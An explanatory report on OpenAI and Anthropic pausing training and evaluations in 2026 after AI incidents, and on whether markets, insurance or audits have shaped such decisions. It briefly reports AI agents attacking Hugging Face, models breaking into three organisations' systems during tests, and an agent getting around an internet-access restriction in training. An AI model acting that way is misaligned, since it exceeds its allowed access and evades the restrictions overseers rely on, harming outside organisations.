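OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after incidents and internal tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It said in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

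In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the internal tests described at the start.

These decisions delayed valuable work, so they are better evidence of changed conduct than a published promise is, but they don't show why the companies paused. The companies may have feared lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, or their managers may have thought that continuing was too dangerous. The pauses also came after the models had done something alarming, whereas a forecast is meant to warn beforehand.

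No public evidence shows that a prediction market, an insurance premium or a debate between models has changed an AI developer's decision to train or release a model. This is partly because hardly anyone has tried. No developer is known to have made a release depend on a price, and nobody has yet had to comply with the new audit requirements. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume the training run in August. From 2028 an auditor in Illinois could check whether such a decision followed the company's own framework.
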